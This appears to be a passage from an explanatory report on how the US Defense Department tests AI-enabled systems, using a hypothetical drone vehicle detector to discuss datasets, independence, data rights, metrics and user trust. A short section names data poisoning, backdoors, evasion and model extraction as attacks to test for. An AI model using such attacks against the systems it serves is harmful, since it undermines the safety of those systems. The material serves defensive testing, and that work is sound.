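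| A safety strategy for critical functions that use AI | A short analysis while a soldier reads the boxes, and a longer one if the detector steers the drone |
| A monitoring plan | Monthly checks of field video and a list of changes that call for new tests |

The risk-based level of test is an assessment of how much testing the risks justify. It lets testers concentrate on conditions where a failure would be likely or serious, and under the Department of Defense instruction, they use it to arrive at a scope they can defend. The instruction also requires the plan to include an integrated decision support key, which lists the kind and amount of data needed for each coming decision. The drone's key might state that a decision on the first small batch needs the contractor's recall figures and one Army range test, while full production also needs the platoon trial.

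The operational test agency then writes its own, more detailed test plan. The plan must explain how the test data relate to the training data, which data are real and which are synthetic, and how the testers will track versions of the data and the model. It must also state when and how often the contractor trains the model, and whether any training happens during the test. If the contractor wants to retrain the detector on the third day of a two-week trial, for example, the plan should already specify the regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did.

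The test plan must also satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, if it applies. The directive would probably not apply to an unarmed drone whose operator reads the boxes and decides what to report, but it could apply to a version that chose its own targets.

The lists require a lot of documentation, and a cheap drone for one brigade may not justify all of it. Such a programme can use the risk assessment to justify less testing, but its master plan must still cover all eleven items. The documentation is more useful when it is detailed. A scout can do little with a model card that gives a single recall figure of 80%, but if the card breaks that figure down by terrain and light, a platoon in a forest at dusk could use it to decide when to search by eye.

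### Attacks on the AI

The manual extends live fire testing, which began with munitions and vehicles, to attacks on AI. Survivability and lethality testing of an AI-enabled system must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, along with other techniques for countering AI. Testers must also consider how the system's data, model and sensors give an enemy new points of attack. These requirements come from department policy and have no exception for an uncrewed reconnaissance drone, which the live fire statute would normally not cover.

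In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data that developers use to train or test the model. In evasion, the attacker deceives the finished model, for example with paint or netting that makes a truck hard to detect. Interrogation means sending queries to a system to get information from it. The glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI and makes little sense in a list of attacks. Security researchers usually use "extraction" to mean that an attacker recovers a working copy of a model, or some of its training data, by studying its answers.

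Testing for evasion fits easily into existing practice, since the platoon's trial already includes an opposing force with camouflage and decoys. That force can try to fool the detector as well as the soldiers. To test for interrogation and extraction, a red team could work with a drone as if the enemy had captured it, then report what it learned.

Poisoning is much harder to test for, because the damage happens before the operational testers arrive. They can check where the images came from and who had access to them, and they can look for strange behaviour. The manual can require testers to include poisoning in their work, but they can't rule it out, because they could still miss a backdoor of the kind the National Academies described.

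### No pass marks

The manual calls for an independent test dataset that covers the operating conditions "with statistical significance", but does not define the level. It sets no minimum score for any metric, no confidence level and no minimum number of test cases. Performance targets come from each programme's own requirements.

There are good reasons not to set one minimum score for the whole department. A model that orders spare parts and one that warns of incoming missiles have to balance missed cases against false alarms differently. A score also depends on the test images. The same detector might find 95% of trucks in open desert and 60% in a forest, so a universal minimum of 90% recall would encourage programmes to test on desert images. A detector with mediocre recall may still help a platoon that would otherwise search by eye. Congress sets no number either and leaves the judgement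 to the Director.

The objection is that a programme can set its own target and then meet it by chance. Suppose the drone must achieve 85% recall and is tested on 50 vehicles. A detector that finds 43 of them scores 86% and appears to pass, but a detector with a true recall of only 80% would find 43 or more about one time in five. A company that could repeat the test with slightly different versions would probably pass before long.

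A stricter rule could require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 85%. The detector would then have to find at least 48 of the 50 vehicles. A detector with a true recall of 80% would do this only about once in 800 tests, but one with a true recall of 90%, comfortably above the requirement, would fail almost nine times in ten. The Army could reduce both errors only by testing on more vehicles, which would cost the programme more money.

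The manual was right to leave out universal scores, but it could have required every master plan to state its own threshold, confidence level and test conditions before testing starts. The general instruction already requires testers to set the criteria for accepting shared test data in advance. Without a similar rule for the model's performance, the drone's programme manager and testers can still negotiate what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

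## How can testers stay independent when the developer holds the data?

A pass mark set in advance protects the drone's test only if the contractor has not already used the test images to choose its detector. To address this risk, the Defense Department's 2024 manual divides the data for a learned component into four sets and withholds one from the developer.

### The four datasets

The contractor uses the training dataset to fit the numbers inside the detector. It uses the validation dataset to check progress and to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far each step may change the numbers. (This is not validation in the engineering sense.) After training, the contractor and the government testers both score the detector on a shared test dataset, so that they measure it the same way. The testers then score it again on images the contractor has never had.

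| Dataset | Who holds it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, who must give testers access | Fitting the model, never judging its operational performance |
| Validation | The developer, who must give testers access | Checking progress and choosing training settings |
| Test | The developer and the testers | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do |
| Independent test | The testers, with help from a "trusted agent" | Measuring performance on realistic data the developer has never seen |

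The validation images come from the same population as the training images, and the shared test images may too. If the contractor took 10,000 desert images in one summer and split them at random, a high score on the shared set would show only that the detector works in that desert in summer. The independent set has to represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, include both familiar and new kinds of examples, and allow for erroneous inputs. For the drone, testers might add images of snow, images of unfamiliar trucks and images taken through a smeared lens.

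Other paragraphs of the manual make this scheme less clear. One directs the test agencies to withhold "the test datasets", even though the developer is supposed to have a copy of the test dataset. Another requires only that independent tests include data "not used for training", a condition the shared set would meet. A programme office could cite either paragraph to defend a weaker arrangement than the four definitions describe.

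DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice that also falls short. Developers set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, then divide that portion into a set for themselves and one or more sets for outside testers. If the contractor owns the images, its staff have already had access to the outside testers' sets. Those images also come from the same flights as the rest of the data. Two consecutive video frames count as different items even when they show the same truck from almost the same angle.

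The guidebook recommends that testers help divide the data. It also says they should insist on accrediting (formally approving) any data reserved for independent tests. Testers are in a stronger position when the government owns the footage, because they can hold some back before the contractor receives the rest.

For language models, public test sets are an even weaker safeguard. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) recommends private test data for each task, since developers will probably train on everything public. The recommendation comes from a project that the Director's office sponsored and Freeman, Adams and colleagues carried out (*Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, 2024).

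### What happens when a developer reuses test data

Suppose the contractor trains 20 versions of the detector, and each would classify 80% of images correctly in the long run. The contractor scores all 20 on the same 400 images, half of which contain a vehicle. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the versions will therefore score between 78% and 82%, and a few will score higher or lower by chance.

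The contractor keeps the version with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The expected score of that version is therefore about 84%, even though it is no better than the other 19.

The usual 95% confidence interval around a score of 84% runs from 80.4% to 87.6%, which excludes the true figure of 80%. The formula assumes a single test of a single model. On 400 new images, the winner's expected score would be 80%. If the contract required 83%, the contractor could honestly report a pass for a detector whose true accuracy is below the requirement.

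For a given number of versions, chance raises the best score most when the versions' errors are independent. Detectors trained on similar images tend to miss the same difficult trucks, so chance raises their best score less. If the correlation between any two scores were 0.5, the expected best of 20 would be about 82.6%. But a contractor may try far more than 20 versions. With 200 independent ones, the expected best would be about 85.5%.

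The manual allows repeated training, which does little harm if the contractor bases its choices on validation data and uses the shared test set only once, at the end. But outsiders can't tell from the final score how many times the contractor used the test set.

Reusing the independent dataset can also make it a weaker test. Each time the testers report a score and the contractor submits a new version, the contractor learns a little about the hidden images without seeing them. The contractor still needs to know what to fix, so testers can report that the detector misses trucks under nets at dusk without handing over the pictures, then test the next version on new images. The manual helps by calling for the independent set to grow over time, under a plan in the programme's requirements and test documents, but it sets no limit on how often testers may use the same images.

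### The trusted agent, and who pays

The programme manager must work with the operational test agency and the live fire testers to establish a trusted agent, who helps build and maintain the test datasets. The test agency then works with the agent to select the data for independent testing and withhold them from the developer. For the drone, an agent could find footage, hire people to mark the vehicles in it and store the results. An agent with access to the contractor's files could also check the reserved images against the training images without showing either side the other's data.

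The manual doesn't define "trusted agent" or specify whom the agent must be independent of. The developer can't sensibly be the agent, since it isn't allowed to see the independent data. A government laboratory would be a reasonable choice, but the manual does not exclude a company that already works for the programme office and hopes for more work.

This arrangement weakens managerial independence, which under IEEE 1012 means that the people checking a system decide what to examine and how. The drone's programme manager helps choose the agent, provides the infrastructure for test data and must get the testers access to the contractor's material. If the servers arrived late or the agent had too few annotators, the testers would be left with a small or outdated dataset, so a programme manager who wanted a good result would not have to tamper with anything. However, the test agency has a say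 in setting up the agent, and the Director can reject an inadequate plan if the programme is on the oversight list.

The programme also pays for the independent data, as it does for other tests, because the manual creates no separate budget for it. Learned components put more strain on financial independence. A conventional field test has an end date, but someone has to keep filming and labelling new vehicles for as long as the dataset grows, and that work is easy to cut.

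### What testers need from the contract

To be technically independent, testers must assess the system themselves, with their own tools. To test the drone's radio, they can measure it at a range. To test the detector, they need their own images and preferably their own annotators, since people who follow the contractor's marking rules will repeat the contractor's mistakes. If they use synthetic images, they also need to avoid relying on the contractor's simulator.

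Testers need to see the training data, partly because they cannot otherwise prove that their own dataset shares no images with it. If the contractor refuses, they can film new scenes after training has ended. This gives them a fair score, but if a detector fails in snow, they can't tell from the score that the contractor never trained it on snowy scenes.

The manual lists the access that testers should seek through the contract. It covers four main things, each of which would help with the drone in a different way:

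- With the training and validation datasets, testers could look for gaps, marking errors and overlap with their own images.
- With the model's architecture and trained parameters, they could run the exact file on a government computer and study how an enemy might fool it.
- With the hyperparameters and other details of the training method, they could repeat the training and see whether the reported recall was a lucky result.
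- With access to the developer's computing environment and version records, they might be able to count how many detectors the contractor tried before choosing one.

However, testers only advise on the contract. The programme manager must ensure that testers get access, but can't give them what the company never agreed to provide. The Director's legal right to see any record in the department does not clearly extend to files that stay on a company's servers.

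An older Pentagon brochure, *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, explains that the standard defence clauses do not themselves require a company to deliver technical data or software, so the government has to require delivery in each contract. The brochure warns that access alone may not protect the government's interests and suggests a priced option, which lets the government buy the data later at a price agreed in advance.

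The Defense Department may have a contractor's data but not be free to share them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property and Technical Data in DOD Acquisitions*, a contractor that developed an item entirely with private money may, with some exceptions, restrict the department from releasing the related technical data. Such a restriction could hinder a test agency that wanted an outside laboratory to examine a commercial detector.

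A contract for AI as a service creates a further problem, because the model stays on the vendor's computers. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's legal analysis of Pentagon AI contracts, notes that the government may be unable to do anything to the model directly. To score the model, testers would have to send their secret images to the vendor. The contract could forbid the vendor to keep them, but the testers would have to trust it to comply.

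Testers can avoid depending on the developer by holding their own copy of the model. The Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the vendors had shared their raw model weights (the trained parameters), because the government could do much more with them than with access alone.

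### Why vendors hold back

Most of the public evidence concerns industry's objections to proposed rules, not refusals in particular AI tests. The clearest case is the AI bill of materials that the Army suggested in 2023. According to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024), the document would have resembled existing lists of software components. Breaking Defense reported that it would also have outlined the training data.

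In August 2023 Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, called the idea "critical". On 22 April 2024 he told reporters that after feedback from industry, the Army would instead ask for a summary card with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. He said the card was less threatening to companies' intellectual property, and that the Army had wanted to understand security risks, not reverse-engineer anyone's product. A tester could learn what the detector is for from a card like this, but probably not whether a test image was in its training data.

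That July, the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents more than 1,700 companies, objected to what it called the Pentagon's "take-all" approach to intellectual property and asked for protection of trade secrets (NDIA, 2024). It argued that a trained model can retain information from a company's proprietary data, which can then reach the next customer. It also warned that small firms can't afford long negotiations over rights and are likely to walk away.

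Vendors of conventional military equipment have refused access too. Trope cites a 2006 GAO report in which Air Force officials said some suppliers for the C-17 transport aircraft had declined to provide technical data needed for maintenance. For AI, the DoD guidebook says contractors are likely to be reluctant to share synthetic training data, which they may regard as valuable property, and that testing will take longer as a result.

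The companies have a good argument against giving the government, and possibly their competitors, free use of a model they paid to develop, but a weaker one against letting testers inspect it. A contract could let testers examine the training data in a secure room without taking copies. Another option is a government-controlled environment like the one the Army was building under Project Linchpin, where Army staff could check and retrain outside companies' algorithms.

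NDIA's own comments support inspection. The association complained that most "open-source" models come without their training data or source code, which makes their integrity harder to investigate. It also asked the Pentagon to develop a framework for independent verification and validation of AI.

The guidebook also suggests asking companies to price different levels of data sharing in their bids, while testers estimate how much time and money each level would save. If access to the drone's training data added $200,000 to the bid but saved $300,000 in test flights, the programme manager would have a financial reason to buy the access. This works best before the contract is signed, while companies are still competing for the work.

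### What the contracting rules of 2025 and 2026 changed

On 30 April 2025 the Pentagon issued its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* for the whole acquisition workforce (DoD, 2025), followed by a supplement on AI that August. According to Trope, the guidebook replaced advice from 2001 that favoured acquiring only the rights the government absolutely needed. The supplement advises programmes that will retrain models or move them between platforms to plan how to secure rights to training data, model weights and documentation.

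Testers may benefit, since they need much the same material. But the supplement's list of programme objectives, as Trope quotes it, is mainly about retraining, modifying and maintaining systems without depending on one vendor. The list includes compliance with responsible AI requirements but not independent testing. A programme that doesn't plan to retrain its model could follow this advice without asking for the training data.

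The department has also reissued its manual on buying and managing contractor-prepared data, which it had last updated in 1993, according to DoD's *Intellectual Property Cadre* web page.

The January 2026 AI strategy required the department to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services within 180 days. This language covers what the military may do with a model, but gives testers no right to see how the company made it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic early that year was also about use, as the company refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

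Another part of the strategy could help testers more. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy officer (Courtney, 2026), describes an order requiring programme managers to ensure that systems' interfaces are exposed and documented well enough for outsiders to connect components without the main contractor's help. Testers could use those interfaces to feed their own images to the drone's detector. But the strategy also calls for deploying vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to negotiate access or collect new test data.

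Courtney points out that the new terms apply only to future contracts, and that the government often accepts commercial licences, which can limit a model to particular programmes, users or environments. Under such a licence, a test agency might need the vendor's permission to run the model. Trope adds that the Pentagon increasingly buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which do not have to contain the standard procurement clauses. Without those clauses, testers get only the access that the programme office negotiated.

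Courtney proposes a standard clause that would let every part of the department use, modify, test and redeploy a model, and expects it to cause friction with some vendors. The paper also calls for an AI bill of materials recording where the training data came from, what they cover and which hyperparameters the developer used. Congress's explanatory statement on the defence act of December 2025 would also extend the policies on software bills of materials to AI "where feasible". If the Pentagon acts on it, vendors will again face much of the disclosure that the Army dropped in 2024.

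## How do the guides tell testers to measure a model and its users?

Once the drone's testers have images the contractor has never seen, they must decide what to measure, how many images are enough and how to test the scouts who will use the detector. The 2024 manual leaves most of these choices to them, but guides from two Pentagon offices can help. On 20 May, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing the model, its integration into a larger system, its users and its performance in operations. The developmental test office released a guidebook of more than 130 pages for government test teams in February 2025.

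### How much authority the guides have

Neither set of guides is binding. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain that instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks give practitioners details on how to do it. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* web page lists each framework as something "to consider" in a test strategy. A programme manager can therefore refuse to pay for a method that only a guide recommends. The advice gains force if the working group writes it into the drone's master plan and the Director approves it.

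One of CDAO's aims was to strengthen testers' position by turning best practices into policy, according to its February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*.

The developmental guidebook claims a binding basis for one of its demands. DoD Instruction 5000.61, which covers modelling and simulation, requires verification, validation and accreditation of models and their data, and the guidebook applies this to learned models too. For the drone, someone would have to check that the marks on the trucks are correct and that the images suit the mission, then approve the data and the detector for that use. But the guidebook also warns that "model" means something different in machine learning than in simulation, so a programme manager could dispute whether the instruction applies. Even if the manager accepts that it does, each service or agency decides who gives the approval,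 and that person need not be a tester.

### From the model to the mission

The model framework covers the detector on its own. Under it, testers should assess bias, robustness and resilience as well as whether the detector's answers are correct, and document the data, methods and measurements throughout. Some of its test methods don't require people to label the images. In metamorphic testing, for instance, testers change an image in a way that should not matter, such as flipping it left to right, and check that the detector still draws a box around the same truck.

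Systems integration comes next, but the framework advises testers to wait until the detector has completed its stand-alone tests and the rest of the drone is stable. Engineers then connect the parts a few at a time and test after each step. The tests need to cover functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. If the detector's boxes start to lag when a newly connected radio is transmitting, the engineers know where to look without taking the drone apart again, as they would have to if they had connected everything at once.

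The DoD guidebook warns that runtime assurance gives testers more to check. This is the general name for designs like NVIDIA's, in which a monitor can switch from the learned component to a simpler alternative. Testers have to check the monitor, the alternative and the switching, as well as the model. If the drone's alternative is a scout searching by eye, they also have to check that the scout is alert enough to take over.

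CDAO's human systems integration framework covers the scouts, and its operational framework covers the whole drone on realistic missions. CDAO uses "operational testing" to mean any test under realistic mission conditions, including tests during development, which is broader than the legal definition. The operational framework lists five difficulties that AI makes worse: finding enough resources, predicting field performance from test results, working out what causes good and bad performance, dealing with new kinds of attack, and tracking drift.

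The frameworks overlap, and a tester would use several at once. For example, a smeared lens might raise the model's false alarm rate, which would give the scout more boxes to check, which might make the platoon miss the column. The developmental guidebook summarises all four frameworks and adds advice on when to start. It recommends involving testers while the contractor is still collecting images, because a poor choice of data is easy to correct then. The guidebook covers machine learning. It treats software that follows human-written rules as ordinary software and leaves most of generative AI to a later edition, though CDAO has a separate toolkit for generative AI. If the drone searched on its own with no scout watching, testers would also use the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers systems that remove or greatly reduce the operator's role.

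### The shared test software

CDAO also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a programme that supplies software for testing models. According to the office's short description, the products address model testing, reproducibility, traceability, and the maturity of the test software. The description lists no individual metrics. The DoD guidebook refers testers to the programme's documentation site for automated tools that help with data preparation and other stages of testing.

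For the drone, reproducibility would mean a second test team could run the same detector on the same images and get the same recall. Traceability would mean the testers could connect each score to the exact model file and images that produced it. Maturity matters because an error in the scoring program would make every result unreliable. Government software of this kind also supports technical independence, since testers don't have to use the contractor's scoring program.

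### Why a good detector can be wrong in most of its alarms

The DoD guidebook warns that contractors and programme offices often choose measurements that do not fit the mission. It gives the example of a hypothetical sensor for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the company only for detecting attacks, the company will penalise missed attacks heavily in training, and the sensor may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it.

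A larger share of alarms are false when targets are rare. Suppose a new version of the drone's detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning it raises an alarm on 1 in 100 images with no vehicle. In operations, 1 image in 1,000 contains a vehicle. Out of 100,000 images, 100 contain vehicles, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 images without vehicles. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are right, although it classifies 99% of the images correctly.

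A test set can hide this problem. If half the test images contain vehicles, as they may when testers want to measure recall with fewer images, 99% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. Testers can still use such a set to measure recall and the false alarm rate, but they must recalculate precision for the share of images that will contain vehicles when the drone is in the field.

To make half of the detector's alarms correct in the field without losing recall, the contractor would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. It would be easier to make the detector less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting finds 70 of the 100 vehicles and raises only 100 false alarms. The sensitive setting finds 20 more vehicles but raises 899 more false alarms, or about 45 for each additional vehicle. A commander searching for missile launchers might accept that many false alarms,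 while one counting supply trucks probably would not.

Engineers plot these choices as a receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows recall against the false alarm rate at different settings. The guidebook suggests that developers train several versions with different penalties for each kind of error to map the curve. It also warns against choosing the version with the best score on a standard measure such as F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number without accounting for how much a missed vehicle would harm the platoon.

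The 8% figure assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same wherever the drone flies, but they don't. The false alarm rate, for example, depends on what the empty images show, and might be 0.2% over open desert and 5% over a farm with sheds and trailers. Waiting for three alarms in a row would still let many of these errors through, because a shed that looks like a truck in one frame will usually look like one in the next two. It would reduce a 1% rate to one in a million only if the errors were independent.

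An enemy can deliberately lower a detector's recall and raise its false alarm rate. If camouflage nets cut recall to 45% and decoys double the false alarm rate to 2%, about 2% of the detector's alarms will be correct. Testers can measure these effects only with nets and decoys like the ones the enemy will use, and the enemy can change them after the test.

### How many successes show that a system is reliable

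Suppose the Army wants to show with 95% confidence that the detector works at least 99% of the time on some well-defined task, such as marking an uncovered truck in daylight. If its true reliability were exactly 99%, it would get through n independent trials without failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. The testers need this probability to be no more than 5%, so that a detector of 99% reliability or worse would be unlikely to produce such a clean record:

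0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Testers therefore need 299 trials with no failures, or 473 if they allow one. To show 99.9% reliability with no failures, they would need 2,995.

Like a strict rule for recall, this rule fails many good systems. A detector with a true reliability of 99.5%, which is better than the Army asked for, would pass all 299 trials only about 22% of the time.

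For the drone as a whole, each trial is a mission rather than an image. A platoon that flew four missions a day for two weeks would complete 56, and even a perfect record would show a reliability of only about 95%. The same limit applies to helicopters and radios, so testers have long combined field results with earlier data from bench and range tests.

Testers can easily collect 299 images, but it is hard to make them independent trials. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 299 pictures of one truck in about ten seconds. If the 299 images come from 30 separate scenes, and the detector always gets either all or none of the images in a scene right, the testers have only 30 independent trials. A perfect score then shows a reliability of about 90%, not 99%. In real footage, results within a scene are usually partly correlated, so testers should count scenes as well as images.

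The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which troops will use the detector. An adversary who studies the drone will look for conditions in which the detector fails. If the detector misses only trucks with one unusual paint scheme, and such trucks make up 1% of the test images, its reliability in the test is 99%. That reliability falls to zero once the enemy paints every truck that way.

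The DoD guidebook calls for new measures of reliability and for keeping the full history of results, because software does not wear out and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in both timing and size. Testers have usually estimated reliability from the average time between failures, which makes sense for parts that do wear out. The guidebook does not specify what the new measures should be.

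### How to cover a million combinations

The testers must also choose which scenes to film. Suppose they identify ten conditions that could affect the detector: terrain, light, weather, season, altitude, camera angle, vehicle type, camouflage, speed and dirt on the lens. If each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test.

Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests because it covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of settings, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of settings to cover. Each test uses one setting for each condition, so it covers 45 of these pairs. At least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are enough if a computer chooses them well.

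The method comes from conventional software, where a fault often appears whenever two particular settings occur together, so one test of that pair is enough to reveal it. But an image detector may find one truck under a net in a forest and miss the next, because the trees or the folds of the net are different. A set of 30 tests would include forest and nets together only about twice, which is too few to estimate recall, and would cover fewer than half of the 64 combinations that any three conditions can form.

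Combinatorial testing also covers only the conditions that the testers have thought of. If an enemy paints a strange pattern on a truck's roof, the pattern is an eleventh condition. The testers will still count 720 of 720 pairs as covered, and they can't tell from that count that they have missed a condition.

Coverage is more useful for comparing sets of images. Set difference combinatorial coverage, one of the research measures the DoD guidebook mentions, is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. If video from the field contains 600 of the 720 pairs and the training images lack 60 of those, the figure is 10%, and the testers know which 60 pairs to film. According to the guidebook, the training and test data should differ, but not too much. Testers learn nothing about new conditions from a test set that is nearly identical to the training set. If the test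 set is completely different, the detector may fail, and testers will learn little from the failure.

Another measure, surprise adequacy, estimates how unfamiliar an image is to a model by comparing the network's internal activity on that image with its activity on the training images. To calculate it, testers need the training data and access to the model's internal activity. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, which had a co-author from the Director's office, raises a broader objection that this example illustrates. It argues that many methods from academic research do not suit defence programmes, where one organisation builds the model and another tests it.

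There is little public evidence on how well coverage measures work in defence. Freeman and colleagues, in their project for the Director's office, tried a tool called CODEX (Coverage of Data Explorer) on software that classifies radio signals. They also released a program that generates synthetic radio data for training and testing. Their published summary gives no sample sizes or error rates, and it does not report whether the classifiers made more mistakes where the tool found gaps. The work showed that the tool can run on such a problem. To show that coverage predicts failures, someone would need to measure the gaps, then test the model on new data inside and outside them.

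The team found that a test harness, the software that feeds data to a model and scores the answers, is fairly straightforward to build for standard classifiers because good open-source tools exist. Testing a complete system with its human users needs more research.

### Looking for the worst case

Design of experiments, which Freeman recommended as a best practice in 2023, relies on results changing smoothly between the conditions tested. The DoD guidebook accepts that the method can work for average performance. For worst-case performance, it warns that the method tends to overestimate how predictable a learned model is, and that covering arrays (the test sets used in combinatorial testing) may also be inadequate. Testers know from physics that an aircraft will behave strangely near the speed of sound, but for most learned models no theory predicts where problems will occur, and the conditions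 that cause them may be scattered among those that don't.

The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To look for the worst case, testers can use each result to choose the next test. They might start with an image in which the detector finds the truck, make a few copies with slightly different light, haze or camera angle, and keep the copy on which the detector is least confident. After repeating this many times, they may reach an image in which any scout would still see a truck but the detector misses it. Mathematical methods can sometimes establish a limit on how wrong a model can be within a defined range of inputs.

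A search like this finds failures without showing how common they are, so it can't replace a test on representative images. If it finds nothing, the search may have been too short. The tools the guidebook describes also assume testers have an accredited simulation, but the guidebook's summary of CDAO's operational framework says simulations are not yet ready for realistic mission testing of AI. For now, testers can use the search to find conditions that may cause failures and then test them on the range.

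### Scouts who trust the detector too much or too little

CDAO's framework for users lists 13 things to evaluate, arranged around the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a decision-making model familiar in the military. The table shows how testers might apply some of them to the drone.

| What to evaluate | The framework's advice | A test with the scouts |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of limits | Check what users know about the system's limitations | Ask where the detector performs badly, then compare the answers with its record |
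| Situational awareness | Use measures beyond users' own reports | Hide the screen and have scouts plot the enemy vehicles on a map |
| Trust and reliance | Compare trust with performance across conditions | Record which boxes scouts accept in desert and in forest |
| Workload | Measure normal and abnormal loads, within safety limits | Time the scouts' decisions during a burst of false alarms |
| Sharing of tasks | Make the programme submit its division of work for evaluation | Compare the planned division with what scouts do when the radio link fails |
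| Training | Test representative troops, not engineers or hand-picked crews | Use an ordinary platoon after the standard course |

The framework defines trust as a user's belief that they can depend on the system, and reliance as the use that follows from that belief. Trust is well calibrated when users rely on the system as much as its performance warrants. Researchers call excessive reliance "automation bias" and unjustified rejection of a machine's advice "algorithm aversion."

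Testers can measure both too much trust and too little by giving scouts boxes that the testers already know are correct or wrong. Suppose a scout accepts 95 of 100 correct boxes and 40 of 100 wrong ones. Accepting the 40 wrong boxes shows too much trust, and rejecting 5 correct ones shows too little. A questionnaire about confidence would not separate the two errors.

An overall average can hide poorly calibrated trust. If a detector's boxes are right 80% of the time in the desert and 30% in the forest, the average over equal numbers of each is 55%. A scout who accepts 55% of boxes everywhere seems perfectly calibrated, but trusts the detector too little in the desert and too much in the forest. This is why CDAO advises measuring trust across operating conditions.

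The rarity of targets also affects how much scouts trust the detector. A scout who trains on a set of images in which half contain vehicles will learn that nearly every alarm is right. In the field, where 1 image in 1,000 contains a vehicle, the same scout will find that about 92% of alarms are false and may start to dismiss them all. The scout would be right about 92% of the time, but the detector would be useless. Testers who want to know how scouts will behave in the field therefore have to let them watch long stretches of empty ground, which is expensive and dull.

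False alarms also add to the scouts' work. If the detector examines one image a second, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 36 false alarms an hour. If each takes ten seconds to check, that adds up to six minutes of work, which a scout can probably manage. But if the drone crosses a farm and raises 30 alarms in two minutes, the scout has five minutes of checking to do in those two minutes. The framework advises testers to measure workload at such peaks as well as under normal conditions, and to check whether users still understand the information when the workload peaks. Testers could count how many alarms the scout skips and measure how long the scout takes to answer the radio.

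CDAO lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews for measuring these topics, but acknowledges that several of the 13 need new survey scales and that two have no ready-made measurement: whether a system's explanations help its users, and emergent behaviour. The framework advises against promising a proper measurement of situational awareness unless the programme has set aside the resources for it.

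The DoD guidebook goes further by treating the person and the machine as a team. It suggests measuring each member's awareness of the situation, how they pass tasks to each other, and whether they have enough resources, including attention. For example, if the detector watches one half of an area and a scout watches the other, testers should see what happens when the boundary moves. The guidebook describes these team measures as incomplete and still a subject of research. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (September 2025), Singh and Szajnfarber also found that testing has concentrated on how well the machine works and neglected how it fits in with its operators.

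According to the DoD guidebook, a good result in a team trial isn't enough evidence, because trials cover too few situations. The platoon might find the column because a scout happened to look at the right hill. The guidebook says testers should record what information the machine and the people had when they made each decision, so that they can tell a sound decision from a lucky one. But Jordan and Sparrow point out that small drones have little room, power or weight to spare for recording equipment, so designers have to plan for it early.

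Lack of independence is also a problem in trials with people. Thirty scouts who each judge 100 boxes make 3,000 judgements, but a scout who distrusts the detector in the morning will probably distrust it in the afternoon. The effective sample for predicting how other scouts will treat the detector is therefore much closer to 30 than to 3,000.

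## What is a test result worth after the model changes?

Suppose the drone's detector passes every test in March, and in April the contractor delivers a new version with higher recall. The Army would like to keep the March results because platoon trials are slow and expensive. But testers got those results with the March detector and hardware, against vehicles and terrain they chose, and a change to any of these can alter how well the drone works.

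### How an improved model makes new mistakes

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when engineers replace an image classifier with a stronger one. They trained the first model on half of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a larger second model on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong. These figures imply that about 9.4% went from wrong to right.

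If the broken images were mostly trucks under nets, a platoon in a forest would be worse off after the update, even if the new detector were better overall. Ricci and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which tends to cause the most reversals, so a lighter update would probably cause fewer. They also trained the new model to preserve the old one's correct answers, which greatly reduced reversals but still left them in about 3.5% of images, or 35 in 1,000.

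Testers would save a lot of work if they could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict this in small language models. A model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and comparisons between the old and new versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task and update. Detectors may behave differently, but for now the safe course is to run the new version on the old cases.

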